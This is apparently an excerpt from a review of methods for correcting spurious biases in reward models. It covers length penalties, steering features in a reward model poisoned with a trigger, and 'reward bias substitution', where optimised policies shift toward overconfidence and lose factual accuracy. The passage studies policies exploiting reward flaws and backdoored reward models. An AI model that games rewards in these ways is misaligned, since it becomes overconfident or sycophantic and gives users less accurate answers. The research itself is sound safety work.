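Residual correction for paraphrases introduces errors on 6.2 per cent of the original pairs and fixes errors on 20.5 per cent of the altered ones. On a mixture, it improves accuracy only if more than about 23 per cent of the pairs are altered. For added phrases, the threshold is about 5 per cent. Steering can introduce many more errors. In a smaller reward model, it reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to about 60 per cent.

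In the poisoned model, steering the selected features repaired 95.1 per cent of the rankings flipped by the trigger, compared with 14.1 per cent for a control of 200 random features. For paraphrases, the figures were 35.4 and 34.8 per cent. The method had therefore located the trigger but not the cause of the sensitivity to wording, which the researchers think is tied to legitimate content. They did not train a policy on the corrected rewards.

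### When length matters to the reader

The assumption that the added phrases should not affect the score is questionable, because a reader could reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a warning that it may be misleading. Whether the reward model made a mistake depends on a judgment about whether the warning should count.

Length raises the same problem. A reader who asks for a date wants a short answer, but one who asks for a proof needs all the steps. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preferences alone can't fully determine which features are causal. A feature such as length may also affect quality in several ways at once. Fein and colleagues therefore require only that verbosity should not make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one, which is a narrower goal than making rewards independent of length.

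Without such a standard, it is hard to tell whether a correction is sufficient. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length after its correction, the lowest of the methods it compared. Some of that correlation may be remaining bias, and some may arise because longer answers were more complete and therefore better.

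In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) have a language model write separate criteria for each prompt, such as depth of explanation, and then score the answer on each criterion. They give the example of a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and receives a superficial list of bullet points, though a list might suit a different request. Like the language-derived masks for robot states, this method depends on the language model's judgement of what matters.

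*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* avoids listing the spurious features by training the reward model on ties. The method takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question, and labels them equally good. Bullet points then add nothing to the reward when the content is irrelevant. But these ties don't determine how much bullet points should count when the content is relevant, which is the difficulty in the Napoleon example.

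### What happens to the trained policy

A correction can remove a bias from the reward and still produce a worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a strong reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

A token is a word or part of a word. They ran the training four times for each of three values of $\lambda$:

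| | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less factually accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the level of the original model. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, because optimisation moves from one spurious feature to another.

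A simple case shows how it can happen. Suppose that length $\ell$ and confidence $c$ follow a joint normal distribution under the starting policy. Training again penalises departures from that policy, with strength $\beta$. Adding a length penalty with weight $\lambda$ then changes average confidence by

$$\Delta E[c] = -\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,\ell).$$

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, perhaps because expressing doubt takes words, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and confidence rises even if the reward gives no weight to confidence. This covariance is a property of the starting policy, so testing the reward on a fixed set of answers may not reveal it.

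Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing four starting policies for which the same reward, correction and test data lead to a clean success, a success with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. Every score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward.

They also re-examined a published method that fits a curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it from the reward. With all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But improving a policy means choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Using the corrected rewards to choose the best of several answers to maths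 problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one of the reward models.

The size of a correction matters as well. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a policy trained on an uncorrected reward shortened its answers by 35.2 per cent. Three increasing levels of correction changed the length by −4.2, +12.8 and +33.6 per cent. After the full correction, the reward still fell with length among correct answers, but it now rose with length among incorrect ones.

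Some corrections do help the policy. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each maths problem and chose the one with the highest reward, removing the verbosity direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward to be invariant to length, and policies trained on that reward with PPO did better than those trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty.

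Such results don't rule out that a correction replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that five had lowered the true reward in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the trained policy or the answers selected with the reward, but no one had measured enough other features, for any of the 30, to show that the bias had not moved to one of them. The researchers recommend optimising each corrected reward from at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. Even these checks can detect a new bias only in the features that are measured.
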